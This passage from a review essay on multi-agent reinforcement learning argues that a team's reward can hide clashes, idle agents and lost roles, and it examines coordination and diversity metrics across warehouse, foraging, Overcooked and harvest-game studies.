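The researchers used nine settings, ranging from three agents with six tasks to nine agents with 25 tasks or five agents with 100. They trained each algorithm five times per setting. The algorithms differ mainly in how much the agents share. IQL and IPPO train each agent separately, MAPPO and MAA2C use a shared estimate during training of how well the team is doing, and FDQN chooses every agent's action centrally. DQN required too much computation to run in six of the settings, which left 276 pairs of algorithms to compare.

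In 121 of those pairs, the average returns were within 1% of each other. Forced idle time differed at least twofold in 38 of the 121, and conflicts differed at least twofold in 31, all of them among the 38. In 26 pairs, at least one of the two measures differed threefold, and in nine it differed fivefold.

With three agents and six tasks on the smallest grid, for example, FDQN had a return of 214.97 and IPPO 214.86, and both teams finished at practically the same speed. But for every step in which at least one agent had a choice, FDQN's agents lost 0.163 turns on average, compared with 0.040 for IPPO's.

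The proportion of 38 in 121 is rough. In seven of the nine settings, the published results for MAPPO and IPPO are identical on every measure, so any comparison of another algorithm with these two is counted twice. In the largest settings, the returns are uncertain by more than 1%, so some pairs counted as equal may not be. Neither problem affects the example above.

Teams with returns within 1% of each other can also differ more than those returns suggest. On the smallest grid, six tasks are worth 243 points before deductions, and every team that finishes them collects most of those points. IQL's return was 1.6% lower than MAPPO's, but its throughput was 11% lower.

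### More space, more tasks, more agents

Changing the problem size also affected the score and the conflict rate differently. When Cardei and colleagues enlarged the grid, return and throughput fell for every algorithm because the agents had further to travel. Conflicts per decision did not change significantly on the small grids and fell on the large ones. Long journeys presumably spread out when agents become free, so fewer of them choose at the same time.

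Adding tasks raised the return. It also tended to raise the total number of conflicts, mostly because the agents made more decisions. With MAA2C on the largest grid, conflicts per decision fell from 0.074 with 25 tasks to 0.016 with 100.

With 12 tasks, going from three agents to five increased MAPPO's throughput from 0.408 to 0.557, so the team needed about 22 steps instead of 29, but its return fell from 512.93 to 507.39. Most of the fall probably comes from the one-point penalty per agent per step, since five agents working for 22 steps incur a larger total penalty than three working for 29. Somebody who saw only the return might attribute the fall to poor cooperation. The agents did clash more in the larger team, with forced idle time rising from 0.165 to 0.269 per decision. On the largest grid, where there was more work to share, going from five agents to nine raised both the return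 and the forced idle time.

### Penalising conflicts

Perhaps the agents clashed only because nothing in the reward discouraged it. To test this, the researchers retrained three algorithms with five agents and 12 tasks, using

$$r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda N_{\text{loss}},$$

where $N_{\text{loss}}$ is the number of agents that lose their pick in a step, and $\lambda$ was either 0 or 1. They then scored all the teams on $r_{\text{task}}$ alone.

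With the penalty, conflicts fell by 22.4% for FDQN, 11.7% for QMIX (which combines separate estimates of each agent's value) and 3.8% for IQL. Task return changed by less than 0.4% for all three. Even with the penalty, IQL's conflict rate was about three times FDQN's, so the missing reward term was only part of the explanation.

Cardei and colleagues conclude that return may not reveal an improvement in coordination. But the same figures also support the conclusion that conflicts hardly matter in this task.

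### When a difference matters if the score barely moves

In some of the STAT settings, lost turns hardly matter. With 100 tasks, IQL's agents lost about nine times as many turns per decision as MAA2C's, yet the two returns were within 0.3% of each other. An episode with 100 tasks has at most 100 steps in which an agent successfully picks one, so IQL lost at most about 15 turns, out of the almost 2,500 that five agents have over nearly 500 steps.

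This depends on the penalty for a clash, which is very low in STAT. For the gap between those two teams to reach 1% of the return, each lost turn would have to lower the return by more than four points. A loss that large is plausible outside a simulator. STAT grew out of a model of emergency responders tagging casualties, where sending two people to one victim may leave another waiting. An engineer who plans to add more agents, or to move a policy to a setting where clashes do more harm, should care about clashes before they show up in the score.

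The difference also matters when the score leaves out something the user wants. In Level-Based Foraging, for example, the return depends on how much food the agents collect and not directly on how long they take. Each agent and food item in this grid world has a level, and some items need several agents. Agents collect an item by standing next to it and choosing to load at the same time, if their levels add up to at least the item's level.

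With two agents that could see the whole grid, MAPPO scored 0.984 and IQL 0.994, where 1 means the team collected all the food. MAPPO's attempts to load food failed 53% of the time, compared with 19% for IQL. IQL's throughput was 16% higher, so it cleared the grid in roughly ten steps, compared with twelve for MAPPO. When the agents could see only nearby squares, the throughput gap was about 20%, and the scores were again nearly equal. If the agents were warehouse robots paid for by the hour, the MAPPO team would cost more to do nearly the same work.

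Where neither of these applies, I think the sceptic is right, because a twofold difference in a very small quantity is still small. It would have helped if the researchers had reported the number of lost turns behind each ratio.

### A warehouse team that never gets in the way

A low rate of interference can also be a bad sign. The Robotic Warehouse (RWARE) is a grid of shelves and narrow aisles where robots fetch requested shelves, bring them to a delivery point and return them to an empty place. The robots see only a short distance and earn reward only for deliveries, so a new team may wander for a long time without earning anything.

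Cardei and colleagues trained teams of four robots in two warehouses. They counted a movement as blocked when a robot tried to drive forward but ended the step where it had started.

| Warehouse and algorithm | Forward moves blocked | Deliveries per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, MAPPO | 2.08% | 4.70 |
| Tiny, IPPO | 2.90% | 18.53 |
| Small, MAPPO | 0.16% | 0.12 |
| Small, IPPO | 2.27% | 2.71 |

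In the small warehouse, MAPPO's robots almost never blocked each other, but they made only about one delivery every eight episodes. Robots that rarely carry anything to the delivery point are less likely to meet there. IPPO's robots blocked each other fourteen times as often and made over twenty times as many deliveries. The results varied a lot between the five training runs, but they still show that judging the teams by blocked movements would be misleading.

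The number of steps per delivery is even more misleading here. The software records it as 0 when an episode has no deliveries, which lowers the average for a team that rarely delivers. The published averages are 42.3 for MAPPO and 131.9 for IPPO, so MAPPO appears about three times as efficient even though it delivered almost nothing. Cardei and colleagues warn against reading the figure this way.

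The foraging results can be misleading in a similar way. With three agents and a full view of the grid, QMIX had the lowest rate of failed loads, 21%, but collected an average of only 0.16 of the three food items.

### Against a single coordination score

A return can hide a lot about coordination. Cardei and colleagues propose that researchers report several coordination measures next to it, and advise against combining them into one number. They group the measures under interference, joint completion of tasks, participation and efficiency.

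The warehouse example shows that any single measure is ambiguous. A weighted average would be ambiguous too, because a parked team could make up for its missing deliveries by having few blocked movements. Weighting deliveries heavily enough to prevent this would bring the average closer to the return.

There is also no common unit. Agents clash over assignments in STAT, mistime their loading in Level-Based Foraging and block aisles in the warehouse, and nobody knows how many blocked movements are as bad as one failed load. Even participation needs some thought. For Level-Based Foraging, Cardei and colleagues measure how evenly agents take part in successful collections:

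$$\text{balance} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log N},$$

where $p_i$ is agent $i$'s share of all participation and $N$ is the number of agents. Three agents with equal shares give 1. If two do half each and the third does nothing, the balance is $\log 2 / \log 3 \approx 0.63$. Whether 0.63 is a fault depends on whether the job needed a third agent.

Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that choosing measures takes judgement, because someone has to decide which moments in a new task call for coordination and what to count then. They also acknowledge that most of their comparisons are observational. Outside the scaling tests and the penalty experiment, they did not change the clashes to see what happened to the score, so they can't say that fewer failed loads caused IQL's higher throughput. All three of their environments involve moving around a space, which leaves out teams that mainly negotiate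 or plan.

### Spare agents and shared credit

Clashing agents waste a few turns, but having more agents than the job requires can interfere with training.

Many algorithms split the team's expected reward into a value for each agent, so that each one can learn from its own share. *Value factorisation* is the general name for this. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced a simple version, VDN, for teams that receive only one joint reward. It assumes that the values add up:

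$$Q_{\text{team}} = Q_1 + Q_2.$$

$Q_{\text{team}}$ is the estimated value of the two agents' actions together, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the values of each agent's own action. Adding $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ gives a poor estimate of $Q_{\text{team}}$ when one agent's contribution makes the other's unnecessary. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two agents that each look after one broken component. Suppose the components are pumps, a repair costs 1, and the team loses 10 only if neither pump works.

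| Who repairs | True reward | Best additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | −10 | −7.5 |
| agent 1 only | −1 | −3.5 |
| agent 2 only | −1 | −3.5 |
| both | −2 | +0.5 |

The estimates come from giving each agent a value of −3.75 for doing nothing and +0.25 for repairing, the closest fit if the agents try all four combinations of actions equally often. Repairing looks better for each agent, so both repair, and the team loses 2 when it could have lost 1. The same rule would be right if the site needed both pumps. QMIX can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways than a sum, but raising one agent's value still can't lower the team's. So if repairing looks better than doing nothing when the partner is idle, it can't look worse when the partner is already repairing.

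Singh and Rosman (2023), in *The challenge of redundancy on multi-agent value factorisation*, tested the effect of spare agents in a StarCraft battle. Each side has four banelings, which decide the battle, and 20 zerglings, which help most by staying out of the way. Singh and Rosman also made versions with 15, 10 and no zerglings.

They compared VDN and QMIX with their own method, the relevance decomposition network (RDN). RDN first trains one network to predict the team's value from all the agents' observations and actions. It then uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes as a backward pass that redistributes a network's output, layer by layer, over its inputs. The shares add up to approximately the original output. If the network predicts 10 and one baneling's observations and actions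 receive 4 of that, the baneling trains towards a value of 4.

RDN had the highest win rates on all four maps, and VDN improved as the number of zerglings fell. But with no zerglings, every algorithm did worse than with ten. Singh and Rosman suspect that a few extra units help the team explore early in training. If so, agents that are redundant in the finished strategy may have been useful while the team was learning it. But removing the zerglings also changes the battle, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they were.

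Bhustali and colleagues later compared trained teams with a nearly optimal plan at different levels of redundancy. They simulated four deteriorating components, each with its own agent, and varied how many had to work for the system to run. When all four had to work, the costs of teams trained by decentralised methods were on average 0.3% higher than the plan's. When any one was enough, they were 10.3% higher. Even with an algorithm that gave every agent full information, costs were 6.8% higher, so full information was not enough for the agents to work out which of them should act.

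The total cost showed that these teams did worse, but not why. When it was split into repairs, inspections, call-out charges and the risk of failure, no single item explained the excess. Some teams repaired too much, while others timed their visits badly or let the risk grow. When the system needed only one working component, the near-optimal plan maintained the two that were cheapest to repair and let the other two fail. Most of the trained teams also let the expensive components fail, but they lost money by coordinating poorly on the cheap ones.

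### A cheap estimate of each agent's importance

To look for spare agents in a finished team without scoring every subteam, an investigator can use the faster estimate by Mahjoub and colleagues. They call it Agent Importance, and it idles one agent for one step at a time:

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_t - r_t^{-i} \right).$$

Here $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, $r_t^{-i}$ is the reward it would have received if agent $i$ had done nothing in that step, and $T$ is the number of steps. The software copies the environment once for each agent. It runs the team's real actions in the original, runs the same actions in copy $i$ but with agent $i$ idle, and takes the difference between the two rewards.

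In foraging and warehouse tasks with four agents, the estimates correlated at 0.98 or higher with both the Shapley values and the rewards each agent earned individually, which the agents never saw. In a foraging task with agents fixed at levels 1, 2 and 3, the estimates also ranked the agents in the right order.

The warehouse correlation is less impressive than it looks because the only reward is for a delivery by a single robot. Idling that robot at that moment removes exactly its own reward. Foraging is a harder test because agents share some of the food.

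Agent Importance can also mislead an investigator who is looking for redundant agents. Suppose three agents of level 1 load an item of level 2. Any two would be enough, so idling any one of them changes nothing, and all three receive zero even though the collection required two of them. An engineer who removed every agent with zero importance would remove all three. The metric also gives credit only for the step in which the reward arrives, so a robot that cleared the way ten steps earlier gets none for doing so.

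Mahjoub and colleagues used the measure to investigate why MAA2C beats MAPPO at Level-Based Foraging, although their single-agent versions usually rank the other way round. In one training run, MAA2C's agents were more equally important, which the researchers took as a sign of more cooperation. But agents that each collect their own food can also be equally important, so this reading has the same weakness as Heuillet and colleagues' reading of equal Shapley values. Another comparison is more useful for diagnosis because it revealed an unequal workload that the score alone would not have shown. When the agents did not share one network, a few of them made most of the contributions and the team scored less.

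Later methods try to find important agents without testing each one in turn. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a second set of agents to decide, at every step, which team members should act at random. These agents are rewarded for disrupting many members but must keep the team's reward close to normal. The method treats the members they rarely disrupt as important. The paper tests this by randomising the most important agent at each step and comparing the change in reward with the change from randomising an agent picked by chance. In all seven tasks, the method picked more influential agents than three alternatives did, by 11% to 118%. In a StarCraft battle of 27 units against 30, it picked the units on the flanks that spread out to surround the enemy.

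Because this method can disrupt several agents at once, it should be able to show that a team can spare either of two interchangeable robots but not both. It would presumably still have to label only one of them as important.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures how an agent's action changes its teammates' certainty about what to do next, without using the reward. For example, if one agent steps on a key that opens a door, its partner may stop hesitating between two routes and head straight for the door. The method credits the first agent for that change, averaged over the orders in which the agents might act. It could also credit a warehouse robot that clears the way for another. But a teammate can be certain of a bad plan, and sometimes keeping options open is more useful,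 so an investigator still has to check that the certainty helped.

Researchers are again using the one-at-a-time test in training, now for teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks one worker agent out of an attempt and credits that agent with the resulting loss of accuracy reward. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares this kind of credit with approximate Shapley values and favors it because it is simpler, needs one rerun per agent and gave a less noisy signal.

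Other researchers use the test to make such teams more efficient. *AgentDropout* (2025) treats messages as redundant if the team does at least as well without them, and removes agents as well as messages. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out a problem with relying on a preserved score. On one coding benchmark, the full team was often no better than a single agent, so almost any pruning would preserve the score there, even if the method could not identify useful teammates.

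### Watching the policies during training

All these estimates describe what a policy does at one moment. *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* (Khlifi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses three simple measures to track policies as they learn Level-Based Foraging and the warehouse task.

Policy entropy shows how undecided an agent is:

$$H(\pi_i) = -\sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid o_i) \log \pi_i(a \mid o_i),$$

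where $\pi_i(a \mid o_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ after observation $o_i$. It is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing in that situation and highest for one that picks at random. Update divergence compares the agent's action probabilities before and after a training update, so it shows how much the agent is still changing. The third measure, task switching, records how often an agent uses each action during evaluation. The name is misleading, because it counts actions such as "move left" and not tasks.

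Taken literally, the task-switching formula can also make an agent's mild preference for one action look overwhelming. It applies a softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each action's count before turning the results into proportions. An agent that moved left ten times and right five times would get 99.3% and 0.7%, when the plain proportions are 67% and 33%.

In one training run on the same foraging task that Mahjoub and colleagues examined, MAPPO's policy seemed to settle early and stay the same for over a million steps, with one movement action dominating, while MAA2C's agents kept exploring and changing. Khlifi and colleagues suggest that MAPPO got stuck because it limits how far each update can change the policy. This plausibly explains MAPPO's lower score and is compatible with the unequal workloads that Mahjoub and colleagues found, but a single run can't establish either.

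The warehouse finding is more doubtful. IQL, VDN and QMIX learn almost nothing there, which earlier researchers attributed to rare rewards. Khlifi and colleagues noticed that the successful policies, from MAPPO and MAA2C, relied heavily on action 0, and proposed that the others failed partly because they had not learned to use it. In Level-Based Foraging, action 0 means doing nothing. If it means the same in the warehouse, the finding is hard to reconcile with the figures from Cardei and colleagues. Their best warehouse team, which used IPPO, made 18.53 deliveries per episode and was almost never idle, while the MAPPO team that delivered almost nothing was idle for 19% of its steps.

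## Cleaning, harvesting and cooking teams: roles the reward curve does not show

The warehouse and foraging studies compare several algorithms on the same task. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) instead used one training recipe for three games and examined what the agents learned to do in each. The reward rose in all three games. In one, the agents divided the work. In another, one agent did most of the work while its partner waited, and in the third, most of the team learned to hold back.

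### One recipe for three games

The agents are small language models with two to four billion parameters. Each agent reads a short description of its surroundings and picks an action by answering with a letter. Untrained models performed very badly. In Cleanup, where agents have to clean a river before apples will grow, one model fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of 5,250 decisions but never turned to face the dirt. Reinforcement learning on the same actions raised this share to 98.4%. The team kept scoring zero, so the algorithm had no better attempts to learn from.

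Mao and Perrault therefore gave the agents a menu of short behaviours, such as "clean dirt at (4, 5)" or "eat apple at (2, 11)". An ordinary program finds the route, makes the moves, and leaves out behaviours that would fail, such as putting down an object when the agent holds nothing. Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model, wrote the behaviours from each game's source code. A fixed procedure then played at random and counted failures to work out what to leave out. This procedure never used the reward, so the menu should contain no hints about teamwork.

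All agents in a team run the same language model, whose parameters stay fixed. Training changes only each agent's own adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The agents can therefore learn different behavior even though they start out nearly identical.

They learn from the team's total alone. In each round of training the team plays several games, and the algorithm compares the score $R_k$ of game $k$ with the others:

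$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score in that round and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If four games bring in 10, 20, 30 and 40 apples, $\mu$ is 25, $\sigma$ is about 11.2, and the last game gets $+1.34$. Training then makes every agent more likely to repeat the choices it made in that game. This includes an agent that spent the whole game standing still.

| Average score per episode | Untrained, with menu | One adapter for the whole team | One adapter per agent |
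|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, apples | 0.00 | 0.10 | 93.25 |
| Overcooked, soups | 0.20 | 2.25 | 6.80 |
| Commons Harvest, apples | 76.63 | 90.44 | 95.68 |

Each trained score in the table is an average over 20 test episodes from a single training run. Those runs used an earlier menu, with exclusions the researchers had chosen by hand. The full recipe has better support because Mao and Perrault repeated it with five training seeds on each of four language models, and every model had a positive average on all three games. Cleanup averages ranged from 60.25 to 105.69 apples, with a standard deviation between runs as high as 50.71. With that much variation, one failed run is weak evidence that a shared adapter always fails.

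### Cleanup: cleaners and eaters

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game Cleanup. Waste builds up in a river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow in an orchard some distance away. At the start of an episode, the river is too dirty for any apples to grow. Eating an apple earns one point and cleaning earns nothing. In the original game, each agent kept its own points, so an agent could score more by staying in the orchard and letting others clean. Mao and Perrault instead gave all seven agents the team's total. A cleaner then earns as much as an eater, which removes the incentive to leave the cleaning to others, but the team still has to do both jobs.

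With private adapters and no role labels, three of the seven agents became eaters, three became cleaners that ate nothing, and one hardly moved. Maps of where each agent spent its time showed the same split between orchard and river.

Because all seven agents shared one adapter, an update that made one agent more likely to clean did the same to the others. The team's score sometimes jumped to about 55 apples during training and then fell back, which fits Mao and Perrault's explanation that a single set of parameters could produce one role for a while but could not sustain both cleaning and harvesting.

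The three eaters took about 57 to 60 apples each, or at least 171 together, but the team's average was 93.25 with a standard deviation of 16.84, so the individual counts can't describe a typical episode. Mao and Perrault don't say which run the counts come from. They write in one place that they checked the roles on one training seed, and in another that their behavioural figures combine five. One unusually good run seems more likely, because chance decides which adapter drifts towards cleaning, and averaging over five runs would have blurred the split between roles. The counts are therefore good evidence that the agents divided the work at least once, but not of how often they do so.

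The river starts too dirty for apples to grow, so any apples at all show that somebody cleaned, but the total doesn't show who. In another variant, the agents kept private adapters but wrote their commands freely instead of choosing from the menu. That team averaged 59.70 apples, all seven agents ate, and the biggest eater changed from episode to episode. Since all seven ate, at least one agent must have both cleaned and eaten. Mao and Perrault rightly count this as a failure to specialise, but a team that took turns cleaning the river would produce the same counts.

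### Overcooked: a cook who waits

For Overcooked, Mao and Perrault used the Asymmetric Advantages layout, in which a counter separates the two cooks but each side has everything needed to make a soup. The trained pair averaged 6.80 soups. One cook chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also did all the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. The cooks never passed anything across the counter.

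The researchers then tested each trained cook alone in the kitchen. One delivered four soups and the other delivered two, so both had learned the whole job. The researchers describe the pair as one worker and one idler, and conclude that the two cooperated less than the reward suggested.

The waiting cook probably did deliver some soup, since the pair delivered 2.8 soups more than the better cook managed alone. The pair also delivered slightly more than the two solo results added together, so the interaction index from the parcel example is $6.80 - 4 - 2 + 0 = +0.8$. That is too small to be evidence of mutual help, especially as the solo results have no measure of spread and a cook may do worse alone simply because it never trained alone. The 72% is also a share of choices, not of time. If each wait lasts only a step or two while fetching an onion takes several, the cook was idle for less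 than 72% of the episode.

In Forced Coordination, where ingredients have to cross the counter, cooks trained the same way delivered 7.57 soups together, and each cook alone delivered none. The solo result adds little, because any cook would score zero alone in that kitchen, however well it had trained. The 7.57 soups are evidence of cooperation and show that agents trained this way can learn to hand things over, so the cooks in the other layout were probably capable of it too.

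Mao and Perrault conclude that cooperation emerges only when the task makes it necessary. The handover counts from Biswas and colleagues agree with this, but two kitchens are little evidence for a general rule. Cleanup doesn't quite fit the rule, since an agent could in principle clean the river and then walk over to eat.

Idle agents are a known problem. Hughes and colleagues cite a "lazy agent problem" as the reason simply rewarding the group's total can fail. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) call it role collapse in *MEAL*, a benchmark that trains teams on long sequences of computer-generated Overcooked kitchens. Once one agent cooks well enough alone to earn a good reward, training puts little pressure on the other to find a useful job. The researchers saw this repeatedly but did not count how often.

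The score is the number of soups delivered divided by an estimate of what one ideal cook could deliver in the same kitchen, so a score well above 1 can hardly come from one cook. In the easiest kitchens, one trained agent scored 1.03, two scored 1.61 and five scored 0.96. The single agent's 1.03 means the estimate is a little low, but not by enough to explain 1.61. A score of 1.61 still doesn't show that the two cooks helped each other, because two cooks who ignore each other could also deliver more soups than one.

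### Commons Harvest: leaving apples on the patch

In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples from six patches. An apple grows back only while at least one other apple remains on its patch, so eating the last one permanently destroys the patch.

The untrained model could already play this game with the menu. In a separate test, it collected 76.73 apples per episode and stripped all six patches by about step 200 of 400. The trained team collected 98.29 apples and still had about 2.5 patches left at the end. Roughly two agents harvested while the others waited.

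The trained team collected 28% more, so Mao and Perrault understate the change when they call the reward "nearly flat". The reward shows that the team improved, but not whether the agents learned to spare the patches or to pick faster, and apples still growing at step 400 added nothing to it.

Waiting wasted a cook's time in the kitchen, but here it kept the apples growing. The waiting agents may not have been responding to the state of the patches, though. They may have learned to wait regardless, as the cook did, with the patches surviving as a side effect. An experimenter could test this by removing the two harvesters and checking whether any of the other agents started to pick. If none did, that would suggest their waiting was a fixed habit rather than restraint.

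### Several outcomes instead of one

Judging such games by behaviour goes back to *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which argued that cooperativeness is a property of a policy, not of a single action, and comes in degrees. The paper measured one behaviour in each game. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while, and the measure was how often each agent fired. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey and both earn a reward if both are close to it when one catches it, so the measure was the number of wolves present at each capture.

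A few months later, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, proposed four measures for an early version of the harvest game. They argued that no single number can describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. Each agent in their game keeps its own apples and can fire a beam that puts another agent out of play for 25 steps. The measures are efficiency $U$, equality $E$, sustainability $S$ and peace $P$:

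$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i},$$

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right], \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i \sum_t I(o^i_t)\right]}{T}.$$

$R^i$ is agent $i$'s total reward, $N$ is the number of agents, and $T$ is the number of steps. $t^i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ collected a reward, and $I(o^i_t)$ is 1 if agent $i$ is out of play at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

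Efficiency is the group's reward per step, which is close to an ordinary team score. Sustainability ($S$) is high when agents are still finding apples late in the episode. If they eat all the apples at an even pace in the first 200 steps of a 1,000-step episode, $S$ is about 100. If they spread the same apples over the whole episode, it is about 500. Peace is the average number of agents in play. With ten agents and 80 time-outs of 25 steps each, it is $(10{,}000 - 2{,}000)/1{,}000 = 8$.

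During training, the four measures moved in different directions. At first the agents wandered almost at random and did quite well, because they left plenty of apples to regrow. After about 900 episodes they had become so good at picking that they stripped the map halfway through each episode, and efficiency fell to less than half its starting level. It began to recover at about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above that level. Over the same period peace declined steadily because the agents had learned to shoot each other, which left fewer of them in play at any time and allowed the apples to grow back.

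So a rising total reward in this game came from conflict. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. In another experiment, they gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did.

Equality ($E$) compares every pair of agents and is 1 when all earn the same. It means something different when a team shares its reward. If the three eaters in Cleanup took equal amounts and the other four agents took nothing, $E$ would be $3/7$, or about 0.43. In the original game, that would suggest that three agents were benefiting from the others' work. In Mao and Perrault's version, every agent receives the same total, so 0.43 reflects only which agents eat.

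Hughes and colleagues added a more direct measure for Cleanup by recording how much the agents cleaned. They then penalized agents for earning more than the others, a crude model of guilt. These agents cleaned more than ordinary ones, and the group collected more apples. The cleaning record shows that the extra apples came from the extra cleaning.

### How differently the agents act

Counting cleaning actions can measure specialisation only in games that involve cleaning. To find a measure that would work in any game, other researchers have compared how often agents choose each action.

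Tomilin and colleagues use an index based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two agents whose action frequencies are $p$ and $q$, it compares each with their average, $m = (p + q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x q(x) \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{m(x)}.$$

The result is 0 if the two agents choose each action as often as each other and 1 if they have no action in common. The index $\mathcal{H}$ is the average over all pairs of agents and all kitchens.

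We can apply this formula to the two cooks in Asymmetric Advantages, assuming for simplicity that the busy one never waits. Sorting their choices into waiting and working gives $p = (0, 1)$ for the busy cook and $q = (0.72, 0.28)$ for the other, so $m = (0.36, 0.64)$. The first half of the formula is $\tfrac12 \log_2(1/0.64) \approx 0.32$ and the second is $\tfrac12(0.72 \times 1 - 0.28 \times 1.19) \approx 0.19$, for a total of about 0.51.

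Suppose the second cook instead spends that 72% plating and serving soup, which the first cook never does, and otherwise works as before. Only the name of the action has changed, so the divergence is still 0.51, the same as for a cook who stands in the corner.

If the index is computed from the game's basic controls, it could even be higher for a team with an idle cook than for one whose cooks divide the work. An Overcooked agent can move in four directions, stay put or press a single "interact" button. A cook who carries onions and a cook who carries dishes might use these controls in almost equal proportions, so their divergence would be near 0. The divergence between a cook who never moves and one who never stops moving would be 1.

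MEAL's own results show that agents can act differently from each other without cooperating. MEAL trains teams on a series of kitchens, one after another, and tests whether they can still cook in the earlier ones. Teams trained with no protection against forgetting had the highest index of all the methods, which means their agents acted very differently from each other. But these teams made almost no soup, with an average score of 0.05 at the end of a series of easy kitchens.

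### Scores that hold while roles fade

Tomilin and colleagues also used the divergence index to test whether a team can lose its division of labour without losing its score. For each kitchen, they recorded the team's score at the end of training there and tracked how far it fell as the team moved on to others. The forgetting score is a weighted average of these proportional drops, with the most weight on early ones. They then repeated the calculation with the divergence index in place of the team's score.

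Online EWC resists changes to parameters that mattered in earlier kitchens but lets that resistance fade. In the easiest kitchens, its forgetting was 0.06 for soup and 0.28 for the index. The team cooked almost as well as before, but its members acted more alike. The gap was wider with the original EWC, whose resistance never fades: forgetting was 0.01 for soup and 0.58 for the index. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that the original EWC pulls the network towards a compromise between all past kitchens, which preserves the cooking but weakens the roles suited to each.

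The finding did not hold for every method. With MAS, which measures the importance of parameters differently, teams in medium kitchens forgot more of their soup-making (0.36) than of the difference between teammates (0.14), and in hard kitchens they forgot both equally. The calculation also counts every drop and treats every rise as zero, so an index that only fluctuated would appear to decay. The published figures don't show how much of the 0.28 comes from this.

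A fall in the index doesn't necessarily mean the agents are cooperating less. Two cooks who once kept to separate jobs may have learned to do whichever job needs doing. The index also doesn't capture every change in roles. It would stay the same if the cook and the server swapped places, because it compares the two agents without regard to which is which. The result does show that the soup count can hold steady while the agents substantially change how they share the work.

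### Roles over a stretch of time

How long to watch before comparing agents also matters. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, give the example of two footballers passing a ball back and forth. At any moment one is kicking and the other isn't, although they have the same role. So they average each agent's action probabilities over a window around time $T$:

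$$\text{role of agent } i = \frac{\pi^i_{T-n} + \dots + \pi^i_{T} + \dots + \pi^i_{T+n}}{2n+1},$$

where $\pi^i_t$ gives the probabilities of agent $i$'s actions at step $t$, and $n$ is the number of steps on either side. They then compare the averages for two agents. If the footballers take turns to kick, each one's average is half kicking and half receiving, and the difference disappears.

The agents' roles can also change within one episode. In a StarCraft battle of four marines against three zealots, action-based diversity was high while the marines looked for good positions, fell when they all fired at the same enemy, and rose again when the enemy broke up their formation. An average over the whole battle would have hidden the middle stage, when the marines cooperated closely by doing the same thing.

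Hu and colleagues add two other kinds of role diversity. One compares where agents go, by measuring how much the areas they can see overlap. This would separate the footballers if they stood at opposite ends of the pitch. The other compares the agents' estimated values, the future reward that the learning algorithm attributes to each. In principle this could separate an idler from a worker, which action frequencies cannot. But it depends on how well the algorithm divides credit, and the example of the two pumps showed that this division can be badly wrong when agents are redundant.

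They designed these measures to help engineers choose a training method, and they advise against sharing parameters where agents' actions differ a lot. Mao and Perrault's results fit this advice. A shared adapter failed in Cleanup, which rewards having both cleaners and eaters, but reduced the team's harvest by only about five apples out of 96 in Commons Harvest, where all the agents have the same job.

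### Giving two agents the same observation

Agents can act differently because they have different policies or because they are in different places. The eight evolved robots that divided the labour while running one network did so entirely because of where they stood. To separate the two causes, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compare what agents would do in the same situation. They collect observations from actual play, feed each one to both agents' policies and measure how far apart the resulting actions are:

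$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|\,n} \sum_{\mathbf{o} \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{k=1}^{n} W_2\big(\pi_i(o_k), \pi_j(o_k)\big).$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the collection of recorded moments, $n$ is the number of agents and $o_k$ is what agent $k$ observed. $W_2$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one would have to shift the probabilities of one policy's actions to turn them into the other's. If both policies are nearly certain of what to do, it is simply the distance between their chosen actions. System Neural Diversity, or SND, is the average distance over all pairs:

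$$\mathrm{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j).$$

SND measures differences between policies, which may or may not lead to a division of labour. The eight evolved robots would have an SND of 0 even though they had clear roles.

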